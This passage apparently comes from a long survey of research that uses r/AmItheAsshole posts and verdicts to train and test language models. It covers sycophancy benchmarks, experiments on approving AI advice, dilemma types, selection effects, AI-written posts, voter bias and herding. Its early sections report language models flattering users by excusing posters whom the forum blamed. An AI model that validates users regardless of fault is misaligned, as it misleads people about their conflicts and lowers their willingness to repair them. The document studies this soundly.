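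The first test has to assume that the forum was right about the poster. This one works even if the forum blamed the wrong person, because it checks the model's answers against each other. A model that consistently clears the mother and blames the daughter passes as easily as one that agrees with the forum, so unusual values alone won't make a model fail.

The test still assumes that exactly one party is at fault. A judge who thinks nobody is at fault can't answer NAH, so has to answer NTA to both versions and gets counted as sycophantic. Klem and Peters give an example from the data in which a 15-year-old got mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A reasonable person could find neither of them at fault. An NTA verdict is supposed to exclude such cases, but commenters don't always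 use the code strictly.

A model can also get a low score without judging well. A model that always answers YTA never clears both sides, so it scores 0%. One that answers by coin toss clears both sides 25% of the time, which is better than GPT-4o's 40% and close to GPT-5's 22%. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained to be less sycophantic also scored 0%, but it gave neither code for most of the posts. Reporting how often a model blamed both sides, and how often it blamed exactly one, would expose these cases.

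The retelling can also drop details that affect the verdict. Alexis Wang audited the pairs in a five-week course project. Her short summary, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, reports that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A student project is modest evidence, but the problem is plausible. If the retelling leaves out the insult, a model can clear the mother on the facts it was given. The forum's members never judged the retold versions. Cheng and colleagues assert that humans would endorse only one side whatever their norms, which is surely true of someone who knows that the two stories describe one conflict. But a person who read them a month apart might clear both narrators, and there is no human figure to compare with the 48%.

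Measured sycophancy also depends on how the model is allowed to answer. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the YTA posters when it could give only a code, but 36% when it answered freely and Cheng and colleagues counted any acknowledgment of wrongdoing as blame. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose from 34% to 49% with the same change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, varied the order of verdict and explanation and the placement of the instructions. Four models gave the same verdict under different structured prompts only 67.6% of the time. The study used equal numbers of stories from four verdict categories, so hard cases were probably more common than on the forum, but the prompt clearly accounts for part of any sycophancy rate.

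### Newer models and consumer chatbots

Nearly all these tests reach the models through an API, the programming interface that developers use. Most people use a chatbot's website or app, where the company may add its own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four newer models both ways, using 1,000 of ELEPHANT's YTA posts and 1,000 of its pairs.

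The table pools the three behaviors with the two-sided test. Its figures are plain percentages, so they aren't comparable with ELEPHANT's scores, which have the commenters' rate subtracted.

| Model | API | Consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

On the two-sided test, ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in its consumer interface than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both sides less often in its consumer interface (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%). Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may partly explain DeepSeek's greater consistency in its consumer interface. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the API rate, since the same company developed the model behind both. Klem and Peters acknowledge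 that their design can't identify which feature of an interface caused the differences.

Their results suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in the original benchmark, and that testing through an API can greatly overstate or understate how much of it the public sees. The researchers also warn against treating the forum's verdicts as objective moral ground truth.

### What approving advice does to people

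The *Science* study tests whether sycophancy does harm in three preregistered experiments on people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from YTA posts and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on seven-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for instance by apologizing. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model instructed either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them.

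| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The figures compare participants who received approval with those who received disapproval. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either outcome, nor did whether participants were told the reply came from a person or an AI system. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75% of participants who received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be part of the explanation.

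Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Developers often train models on people's choices between two replies, and Cheng and colleagues found a small bias toward validation in such data. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

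The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of each difference comes from approval raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The experiments also measured only stated intentions, soon after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later apologized.

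The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments and has the smallest effects. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologize may have owed no apology, and some who met with disapproval may not have deserved it. The experiment is good evidence that a model's approval or disapproval influences people. Cheng and colleagues go further and conclude that sycophancy distorts judgment. That conclusion requires a standard for who was in the wrong, and the forum's verdict provided one only for the imagined conflicts.

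## Which conflicts are posted

A model trained on r/AmItheAsshole learns only from conflicts that someone chose to post. If these differ from the conflicts people have in general, the model may do well on the forum's posts and badly elsewhere, even if every verdict is sound.

### Twenty-nine kinds of dilemma

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analyzed 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with about 11 million comment verdicts. They wanted a list of dilemma types that came from the posts themselves, because existing theories sort moral concerns into a handful of categories and might miss some. They built and applied the list in four steps:

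1. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts, noted the kinds of dilemma they found, and tested and revised the list on another 100 posts. The result was 29 types.
2. They asked 1,227 online participants to read 5,090 posts, nearly always at least three people per post. Each participant chose the types that applied and rated how well each one fit.
3. They turned the ratings into scores. If a post received 16 points in total and 9 of them went to "privacy violation", that type scored 9/16, or 0.56.
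4. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these scores and used it to label the remaining 364,071 posts.

On six broader themes, RoBERTa's scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with the participants' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The figure for a single human rater was 0.58. RoBERTa is therefore nearly as good as one person at this task, but people often disagree about what a post is about, so the frequencies below are estimates.

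Yudkin and colleagues measured blame as the share of comment verdicts, weighted by upvotes, that were YTA or ESH. The average was 31%. The table shows five types for which they report both frequency and blame. A post can belong to several types, and the blame figures cover only posts in which the poster did the act in question.

| Type | What the person may have done | Share of posts | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
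| Relational transgression | Something the other person disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Relational omission | Not done what the other person expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private feeling | Felt something objectionable without showing it | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

The posted conflicts are mainly about obligations within relationships. About 80% of posts use "my" to mention a common relationship, as in "my mother". The most common are friends (16%), mothers (9.5%) and boyfriends (9.5%), although the person mentioned may be a bystander rather than the other party to the conflict. Posts that mention a mother are more often about failing to do what someone expected, while posts that mention a boyfriend are more often about expecting something of someone else. Conflicts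 over following procedures or reporting someone to an authority are more typical of distant relationships.

### Dishonesty and harm

Cheating in a situation that depends on trust (45.3%) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2%) drew the most blame. Intentional harm drew less (39.2%). These differences are small, at 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations. Even for cheating, more than half of the weighted verdicts favored the poster on average.

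The ranking also depends on which cases reach the forum. Its rules exclude violence, so the worst harms are missing, but posters can still describe serious lies. The post that best fit "intentional harm" was about a deliberate insult. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that egregious harms are probably absent, and that they can't say whether people would still judge dishonesty more harshly than harm if the cases were equally severe. A model trained on these verdicts could learn that lying is worse than hurting people, without learning that the harms in the posts were rarely severe.

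### What the US sample compared

Reddit's users are younger than the general population, so Yudkin and colleagues ran a preregistered online follow-up with a sample that matched the US census on basic characteristics. They asked 550 people to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong, and kept 510 of the accounts. Another 144 people sorted these into the 29 types.

The main comparison was of the dilemmas that people reported. The frequencies of the 29 types in the sample and on the forum correlated at 0.73, so types that are common on the forum tend to be common in the sample. But unintended harm was the most common type in the sample, while relational transgression was the most common on the forum. Perhaps people worry about accidental hurts that never turn into a dispute, and have less reason to ask strangers for a ruling on them.

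The paper includes an exploratory comparison of verdicts. Readers of the 510 accounts rated how far each writer was in the wrong. Across the 29 types, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the forum's average blame. Yudkin and colleagues conclude that negative ratings on the forum "reflect real-life wrongness judgments".

The result supports a narrower claim, that the two groups rank types of dilemma similarly. They judged different stories, and averaging over a type hides disagreement about individual stories. Two groups might agree that lying is usually worse than refusing a favor and still disagree about many individual lies. The correlation also doesn't measure whether one group judges more harshly overall. It would still be 0.68 if the paid readers had found every type twice as blameworthy.

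The coding stage is a more direct test, because the 1,227 participants also gave their own verdicts on the 5,090 forum posts. Their verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59, which is substantial but still allows many disagreements on individual posts. Each post had only three or four raters, so chance probably lowered the correlation. But the researchers had chosen equal numbers of posts where the forum cleared the poster, blamed the poster or was divided, which probably raised it above what the forum's usual mix of posts would give. These participants were not the census-matched sample, so the study did not compare the forum's verdicts with a representative group's verdicts on the same posts.

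### Topics and their combinations

Nguyen and colleagues classified posts by subject, whereas Yudkin and colleagues classified them by what someone may have done wrong. Nguyen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each post as a mixture of these groups. It produced 70 groups. They read sample posts from each, named the groups and merged those with the same name, which left 47 topics covering 93.5% of the posts. Communication is the main topic of about 9.5% of all posts, and relationships are the main topic of about 8.3%.

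Most posts involve more than one topic. Nguyen and colleagues asked 285 people to choose topics for posts, and on posts from 2020 that the method hadn't seen, 59% of answers included its first choice. When either its first or second choice counted, the figure was 82%. They therefore describe each post by a pair of topics, and measure how strongly two topics *k* and *k′* attract each other with pointwise mutual information:

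PMI(k, k′) = log₂ [ p(k, k′) / (p(k) × p(k′)) ]

Here p(k) is the share of posts with *k* as the main topic, and p(k, k′) is the share with *k* and *k′* as the top two, in either order. Each increase of 1 means the pair is twice as common relative to the topics' separate frequencies. Nguyen and colleagues treat 0 as the level expected by chance, but it should be nearer 1 because a pair can occur in either order. This doesn't change the ranking. Some pairs are unsurprising, such as restaurants with food. Others, such as race with jokes or children with religion, are probably common because they cause conflict.

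The evidence on how blame varies with topic is less precise. Nguyen and colleagues show the share of blame for each topic as shading in a chart, without percentages. Posts about family mostly ended in the poster's favor. Chen and colleagues summarize a 2022 study in which discussions of relationships and work often drew more supportive responses.

Words about independence were associated with less blame in posts about communication and money, but with more blame in posts about time and work. Posters who were blamed and those who weren't used moral vocabulary (words about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) at similar rates. Moral vocabulary differed more between top comments that blamed the poster and those that didn't. In posts about family and marriage, for example, the blaming comments used words about loyalty and sanctity more often.

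Many of the topics, such as manners, housework and celebrations, are also less serious than "moral dilemma" suggests. Nicholas Carroll, a philosopher on the team, told the Australian National University that people on the forum mostly post about what philosophers would call conventional norms, such as letting passengers off a train before boarding. He thinks this is a reason to widen the philosophers' idea of morality. Because a YTA may mean only that the poster was rude, benchmark builders have reason to be careful with the labels.

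### From a quarrel to a dataset

Most quarrels are never posted to the forum, and datasets leave out many of the posts. The table lists the main filters and how each might change the share of posts with a favorable verdict.

| Filter | Possible effect on favorable verdicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person has doubts or wants vindication | More, if people who know they were wrong don't ask. Fewer, if people who are sure they were right don't ask | Conjecture |
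| The person decides to post | More, if people who expect blame stay away | Conjecture |
| The post satisfies the moderators | More, if the banned subjects include the worst conduct | The rules are known, the effect is conjecture |
| The post attracts comments | Fewer, because posts with a YTA verdict draw more comments | The difference in comments is measured, the effect on selection is an inference |
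| The poster doesn't delete the post | More, if people who were blamed delete more often | Conjecture |

Besides revenge and violence, the moderators' rules exclude posts about reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They note that such conflicts can be moral but are missing from their data. The rules and their enforcement may also change over time. *The blame game* lists romance among banned subjects, yet relationships are the second most common topic in posts up to 2019, so either the ban came later or moderators enforced it loosely.

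Researchers then filter the posts further. Yudkin and colleagues required at least five comments, and this and other cleaning reduced 509,230 posts to 369,161. Nguyen and colleagues required ten, and about 20% of their posts had fewer. Posts with favorable verdicts draw fewer comments on average, so a minimum probably removes a larger share of them. But a few very large YTA threads could raise the YTA average even if YTA posts fall below the minimum just as often.

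*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) excludes from its dataset posts under 50 words, posts that mention Reddit or contain a link, and posts that the poster marked as edited. Posters often edit to answer commenters' questions, so excluding edited posts may remove some of the cases that readers found hardest to judge.

### Why so many posters win

NTA made up 65% of official verdicts in 2018 and 55% in 2019 in Nguyen and colleagues' data. Its share was 72% in the bot's records for the winter of 2022–23.

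One explanation is that most posters did nothing wrong. Yudkin and colleagues favor a version of this for relational omissions, which make up nearly a quarter of posts and receive the least blame. They suggest that people may worry more than they need to about saying no. But the verdicts show only that strangers assign little blame. A mother whose daughter has stopped visiting may still blame her, and the daughter may be worried about her mother's opinion rather than strangers' opinions.

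Posters may also know they are in the right and want to hear it. Needless worry and a wish for vindication would produce the same surplus of NTA verdicts. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking posters to predict their verdict before anyone comments. Worried posters would often predict YTA, while those who want vindication would predict NTA.

The surplus could also come from how posters tell their stories or from lenient voters, rather than from the cases themselves.

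Deletion is a weaker explanation than it first appears. If the forum blamed half of all posters, posts with an unfavorable verdict would have to be a third as likely to survive as the others for 75% of the surviving posts to favor the poster. Deletion after the verdict can't explain the 72% in the bot's records if the bot logged each verdict as it assigned it. But posters could have deleted their posts during the first eighteen hours, when they saw the comments going against them.

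The NTA share fell by ten percentage points between 2018 and 2019 and then rose again. People's conduct in everyday conflicts is very unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The forum was growing very fast, so who posted, who voted or what moderators allowed probably changed. The NTA share therefore can't be a direct measure of how often people who get into conflicts are at fault. It is also a poor estimate of how often a chatbot's users are at fault, because someone who asks a chatbot in private doesn't have to face a crowd or satisfy a moderator.

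### Invented posts and posts written by AI

Readers can't check whether a story is true. A writer who wants attention has some reason to invent a narrator who behaves badly, since YTA posts draw more comments, but one who wants sympathy might invent a blameless narrator. Invented stories could therefore shift the verdicts in either direction.

Language models have made it much easier to invent a story or polish a true one. Scruples and the collections of Nguyen, Yudkin and their colleagues predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people who made up the stories in them mostly had to write them themselves. The Moral Dilemma Dataset and the posts in the study of debating models are from 2024 and 2025.

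Stan Ventures' *AI Slop Is Ruining Reddit for Everyone, Say Moderators* reports that moderators of r/AmItheAsshole and the similar r/AITAH described a surge of AI-written or AI-"enhanced" posts in 2025, and estimated that these may make up nearly half of all submissions. Stan Ventures is a marketing firm retelling reporting by Wired magazine, and the figure is the moderators' impression rather than a count. It also seems to include true stories that people tidied up with a chatbot. Datomancer's *how much of reddit is just ai slop* (2025), a personal blog post, puts the share of r/AmItheAsshole posts "potentially" written by AI at 23%.

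How much such a figure tells us depends on the detector's error rates. If *s* is the share of AI-written posts that a detector flags and *f* is the share of human posts that it flags by mistake, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 23% of posts and catches 80% of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of human posts, about 28% of all posts are AI-written. If it wrongly flags 10%, the AI-written share is about 19%, and more than a third of the flagged posts are by people. At 20%, the AI-written share is only 5%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the flagged share is hard to interpret unless the detector's error rates are known. Removing every flagged post from a dataset could also remove many posts by people who write like a chatbot.

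Moderators also have trouble telling whether a poster is human. TechCentral.ie notes that such checks are inexact and that false accusations can damage a community. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs quotes a moderator of r/biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation, who calls much of the work "pattern recognition" and worries about punishing people who meant no harm.

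AI-written text can also go unexposed for a long time. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes how University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debating subreddit, for months before its moderators revealed the experiment. In some comments, the AI posed as a trauma counselor or a survivor of sexual assault. Reddit said it had detected many of the researchers' accounts.

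Reddit has since expanded its automated checks. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that, by Reddit's own count, these systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day across the site, and that some suspicious accounts have to prove that a human runs them. The checks mainly target spam and coordinated fake activity, so they are unlikely to catch a person who pastes in one invented family quarrel from an ordinary account.

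Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes a newer, optional system in which a language model checks whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit has tested the system in more than 700 communities and plans a wider release later in 2026. If r/AmItheAsshole adopts it, a language model will help select the conflicts used to train later models.

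### When it matters that a story is true

An invented story can still have a usable label. Even if the man with the five-foot sandwich never existed, commenters judged what the post said he did, and a researcher can ask whether a model judges the same text the same way. The two-sided test for sycophancy also works with fiction. Forbes and colleagues needed only situations for their workers to write rules about, so it matters little to them whether someone really wanted to uninvite a friend from a wedding.

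Invented posts distort conclusions about how people live. If someone invents a hundred posts about selfish brides, conflicts over weddings will seem more common than they are. The frequencies that Yudkin and colleagues report depend on posters describing real experiences, although their US sample offers some independent support. Even paid participants sometimes make up their accounts. The researchers discarded several accounts of a birthday party that participants had generated with ChatGPT, which they noticed because the texts were identical.

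Lourie and colleagues preferred the forum to examples written to order because such examples have recurring patterns of wording. Invented posts also weaken this reason, since chatbot writing has such patterns too. If a chatbot wrote many of the posts in a test set, high scores on them may not carry over to real people's accounts of their own conflicts.

The label can become less reliable if readers suspect that a story is fake. They might stop judging it seriously and upvote the funniest reply, or leave the thread to people who haven't noticed. AI-written comments would distort the labels more than AI-written posts, because each comment that contains a verdict code counts as a person's judgment and could set the official verdict.

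## Who votes, and how voters influence one another

A thread's verdict depends on which readers find the post and on what earlier readers have written. Researchers have little reliable information about who these readers are. The evidence on influence is better, because researchers can show people others' verdicts and record whether their own change.

### What is known about the voters

Most demographic evidence describes posters rather than voters, because posters often state their age and sex in a tag such as "F26". Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, found both details in 15.6% of the posts they collected from 2014 to 2020. Women wrote 65% of the 33,421 posts in their analysis, and nearly half of the posters were between 19 and 26.

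*Morality in The Mundane* (2022), a study of the reasons commenters give, estimates that 90% of posters are women. It includes only posts with at least one comment that scored above 100, which may explain part of the difference. It also counts words such as "mother" and "son" as clues to the poster's sex, though in a family quarrel they often refer to someone else. In a check of 300 posts, however, the method matched the human label 94% of the time.

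Commenters have less reason to describe themselves, since the story isn't about them. Betti and colleagues call the forum's users "particularly young, female, and US-dominated", but cite only a picture on the image-hosting site Imgur. The picture probably comes from a survey of members, which would cover only those who chose to answer.

The profiles that Russo and colleagues inferred from commenting history cover far more people but are less direct. Each subreddit has a score from −1 to +1, and a person's score is the average across the subreddits they comment in, weighted by how many comments they wrote in each. Someone who wrote 30 comments in a subreddit that scores 0.6 for age and 10 in one that scores −0.2 would get an age score of (30 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.2) / 40, or 0.4. This means that the person tends to comment where older people do, but not necessarily that the person is older. A 20-year-old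 who comments mostly in gardening subreddits could get the same score.

Russo and colleagues don't report how the scores were distributed, so their work can't be used to estimate how many commenters are women or conservatives. The gender scores are also ambiguous. The paper describes the scale as running from feminine to masculine, but the prompt given to the language model defines −1 as male and +1 as female. If nobody reversed the scores before adding them to the prompts, the commenters' genders were backwards.

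Differences between commenters seem to affect how they write. *Morality in The Mundane* sorted 46,519 commenters by the kind of subreddit they used most. Those who favored art and music expressed worry and concern more often than those who favored news and politics. The sample contains only high-scoring comments by people who had earned a rank on the forum, so it represents successful commenters rather than typical ones.

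People who only vote are harder still to study, because Reddit doesn't reveal who upvoted a comment. They may also be the larger group. Chen and colleagues cite moderators' statistics for August 2026 that list 130,000 contributions a week, compared with the 2.8 million visitors. Even if every contribution came from a different person, fewer than 5% of visitors would have written anything. Nobody knows how many of the others vote, but their votes help choose the comment that becomes the official verdict.

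The voters probably also change from post to post. Betti and colleagues have to assume that each story's judges are a random sample of the forum's judges. But people choose what to read, and a title about a baby shower probably attracts different readers from one about a fantasy football league. Even an accurate survey of the whole forum wouldn't show who judged a particular post.

### Harsher verdicts for men

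*Social Norms on Reddit* (De Candia, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2022) found that male and older posters received more negative judgments. *Morality in The Mundane* reports this finding as young and male posters, but "older" is probably correct, since the 2024 study, which De Francisci Morales also worked on, reports it as older. The age difference is surprising because, in experiments with short invented stories, people judged old and female characters more mildly than young and male ones.

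Betti and colleagues found a similar gap between men and women. The odds of an unfavorable verdict (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. Their totals imply that about 31% of men and 17% of women received one. Men did worse in every topic and age group.

Voters might hold men to a stricter standard. But men might also post stories in which they behaved worse, and then perfectly impartial voters would produce the same gap. De Candia and colleagues compared the verdicts that different groups of posters received, which can't separate these explanations. Betti and colleagues therefore paired each man's post, where they could, with a similar post by a woman. A pair had to meet four conditions:

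1. The texts are close in meaning. A language model turns each post into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists must be below a set limit.
2. A BERT model, asked to guess the poster's gender from the text, gives both posts similar odds of having a male author. During training, the researchers randomly swapped gendered words such as "wife" and "husband" so that the model couldn't rely on them.
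3. The posters' ages differ by at most five years.
4. Both posts have the same broad topic.

They then averaged the difference in verdicts over all N pairs:

gap = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(man) − Yᵢ(woman)]

Y is 1 if the forum blamed the poster and 0 if it didn't. A pair counts as +1 if the forum blamed only the man, −1 if it blamed only the woman, and 0 if the verdicts matched.

With a distance limit of 0.25, the method produced 699 pairs, using only 6% of the men's posts. The gap was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10. Under stricter limits, the gap was small and no longer statistically significant.

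Five people familiar with the forum then rated 100 of the pairs and judged 63% of them similar. The gap was 3 points among the similar pairs and 30 points among the rest. Betti and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from poor matches and that the voters are not biased.

This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The confidence interval for the similar pairs runs from −10 to 16 points, so it includes both no bias and a bias as large as the whole raw gap. The rated pairs were also unusual, with an average gap of about 13 points (0.63 × 3 + 0.37 × 30), roughly twice the figure for all 699. The raters' scores had no significant relationship with the model's measure of distance, so it is doubtful that a stricter limit produced better pairs.

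Across the full set of 699 pairs, most of the raw gap between men and women seems to disappear when their stories are comparable, and it is still unclear whether the remainder is bias. The remaining gap came mainly from posts about friendship and relationships, in which men still did worse. Posts about family, the largest topic, had no significant gap. The researchers suggest that expectations of men and women may differ more in dating than in family life, but some of the other topics had too few pairs to reveal a small bias (travel had 16).

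The researchers suspect that men are more willing to share stories in which they may have been at fault, while women more often come to the forum for support. The raters judged that men had caused more of the events in their stories. This fits the explanation, but doesn't show that men and women differ in which of their conflicts they choose to post. A more direct test of bias would be to show volunteers the same story with the tag "M26" or "F26" chosen at random.

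Even if men and women received the same verdicts, commenters could give them different reasons. *Morality in The Mundane* trained a model to predict commenters' verdicts, extracted the words it relied on, and compared them across posts by men and women. In conflicts at work, comments to women expressed anger more often and contained swear words less often. In posts about safety, comments to women mentioned appearance more often. The study doesn't match similar stories, so these differences could also arise because men and women posted about different events. Men wrote only a tenth of the posts, so the figures for them are less precise.

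A model could learn a bias from the verdicts even if voters were impartial. If men post more stories in which they are at fault, a tag like "M26" (male, aged 26) predicts a YTA verdict, and a classifier can improve its accuracy by counting the tag against the poster. It would then judge a man more harshly than a woman for the same conduct. The chatbots that were harsher on posters with wives or girlfriends in the flattery tests may have learned something similar.

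### How an early comment can win

A comment's score can influence later readers. Reddit usually displays popular comments near the top, so more people read and can vote for them. A reader may also take a high score as a sign that the comment is right. Someone who disagrees with the first twenty replies may leave without giving a verdict, so the tally can become lopsided without anyone changing their mind.

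A simple calculation shows how much a small lead can matter. Suppose two equally good comments have opposite codes, one starts with two points and the other with one, and each new voter upvotes one of them with a probability proportional to its current points. After many votes, the comment that started with two points will be ahead about 75% of the time. If it started with five, that rises to about 97%. Real readers respond to what a comment says, so the calculation exaggerates the effect. Moderators can also hide the scores on new comments for a while, which delays the effect.

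In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the effect of a single vote through a randomized experiment on a news-sharing site whose users rate one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly assigned about 100,000 new comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or no artificial vote. The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes had no comparable lasting effect because other readers tended to correct them.

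An effect of that size could reverse an official verdict when the leading comments are close. If a YTA comment would otherwise finish with 900 points and an NTA comment with 800, a 25% increase would raise the NTA comment to 1,000 and change the verdict to NTA. If the YTA comment finished with 3,000 points, the same increase would not change the verdict.

Muchnik and colleagues didn't study r/AmItheAsshole, so the effect there could be larger or smaller. The bot's records show that the forum's top comments tend to appear within minutes of the post, but this is only indirect evidence of herding, because experienced members may both reply quickly and write well, and someone is likely to think of an obvious answer early. Chen and colleagues based their figures on comments rather than votes partly because they think "social cascading effects" skew votes heavily toward the majority, though they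 don't measure the skew.

The official verdict depends on one comment, so a small early lead can probably change it more easily than the other labels. Counting the verdicts in comments gives early comments no extra weight, but later commenters may have read them. The upvote totals in ETHICS have both weaknesses, since early comments can gain extra weight and later commenters may have read them.

### What people do when they see the split

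A reader who sees mostly NTA comments learns both how many people favor the poster and what their arguments are. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the numbers in a preregistered experiment with 2,159 adults recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each participant read two of the 135 dilemmas described earlier, said whether the poster was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They then saw one of four randomly chosen displays and answered again.

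One group saw what percentage of the forum's comment verdicts on the dilemma agreed and disagreed with their own. Another saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, but not how many commenters each side had. A third group saw both. The control group saw nothing about other people's views and instead assigned the dilemma a topic, which took about as long.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. The last column leaves out participants who started with the highest confidence, since their confidence couldn't rise.

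| What participants saw | Weakened | Of which changed verdict | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| How the forum split | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

Seeing the split tripled the rate at which judgments weakened, although participants received no new facts or arguments. Still, 72.4% of judgments in the group that saw the split stayed exactly the same, compared with 90.9% in the control group. The share of verdicts that changed was 5.7 percentage points higher in the group that saw the split.

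Participants who learned that they were in the minority on the forum weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. In the researchers' statistical model, every additional 10 percentage points of disagreement raised the odds of weakening by nearly 60%. Participants in the majority also gained confidence more often, so learning the forum's view tended to push both groups toward its majority.

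The majority can be the less certain side. One poster had called her friend fat after the friend called her a twig. Of the commenters, 54% blamed the poster, but only 39% of that majority sounded certain, compared with 90% of those who took her side. When study participants saw only how certain each side was, they weakened their judgments 18.5% of the time if the opposing side was more certain and 5.3% of the time if it wasn't.

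When participants also saw how many people were on each side, only their own side's certainty still had a clear effect of its own. Participants in the majority weakened 4.0% of the time if their side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% of the time if it was less certain. For those in the minority, the rates were 18.1% and 20.3%, too close to count as a difference. Chen and colleagues note that confident allies could help a minority hold on to a sound judgment or keep it from correcting a mistaken one.

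Many participants also explained their second answer. One wrote that the nearly even split left them "a little uncertain either way". Another replied, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." In between 60% and 81% of the explanations that mentioned the displayed information, participants treated it as relevant. These explanations are weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group, because they were optional and people don't always know what influenced them.

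The strength of this influence may depend on who takes part. People who usually rely on others' advice, and those who decide on impulse, were more likely to weaken. Men had 29% higher odds of weakening than women. South African participants weakened more than Australian ones, though the comparisons between nationalities were exploratory. If similar differences exist on the forum, a change in its membership could change how strongly its voters follow one another.

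The experiment is good evidence that seeing only a count of strangers' verdicts can change a person's moral judgment, but its percentages don't transfer directly to the forum. Forum readers see arguments, jokes and a ranked page, which might influence them more than a percentage does, and they rarely see an exact split. Participants who received information and then had to answer again may also have guessed that the researchers expected some of them to change. The control group doesn't rule this out, because it answered twice without new information to react to. The experiment also tested only a single exposure, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts.

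### How often outsiders agree with the forum

The first answers, given before participants knew anything about the forum's view, provide a direct test of whether outsiders agree with it. The results for the group that saw the split allow an estimate. If *m* is the number of its 1,072 judgments that were in the minority, then

0.273 × m + 0.079 × (1,072 − m) = 170

because 170 judgments weakened in total. This gives *m* ≈ 440. About 41% of first verdicts therefore went against the forum's majority, and 59% agreed with it.

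That is only 9 points better than a coin toss, but the dilemmas were unusually hard. In 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the less popular side received between 30% and 50% of the verdicts in the comments. Agreement would probably be higher on the forum's usual mix of posts.

It is fairer to compare the participants with the commenters themselves. Across the 135 dilemmas, the larger side received an average of 66% of the comment verdicts, so a randomly chosen commenter would agree with the forum's majority 66% of the time. The participants agreed with it 59% of the time, which is more often than chance but less often than the commenters.

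The seven-point difference could reflect who the participants were. Their average age was 38.7, half were men, and about 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom. The forum's commenters are probably younger and more often American, and a larger share may be women. The participants also judged in 2025 or later, while the posts date from 2020 or earlier, and opinions about some conflicts may have changed in between.

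Herding could also explain the difference, because the participants gave their first verdicts without seeing anyone else's, while many commenters could read earlier replies. If 59% of commenters would have chosen the majority side on their own, influence from earlier replies could have raised the share to 66%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking members of the forum to judge new posts before seeing any comments.

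## How the narrator's framing changes the judgment

Voters on r/AmItheAsshole judge a quarrel from an account by one of the people in it. Narrator framing is the effect of that account on their judgment. The narrator can leave out a fact that would change the verdict, or include the important facts but choose which to dwell on and which to put first. The narrator can also keep the facts and their order but change the words, so that "she left" becomes "she abandoned me". Most research on the forum's posts is about wording, but psychological research on quarrels suggests that people distort their accounts mainly by omission.

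### What each party leaves out

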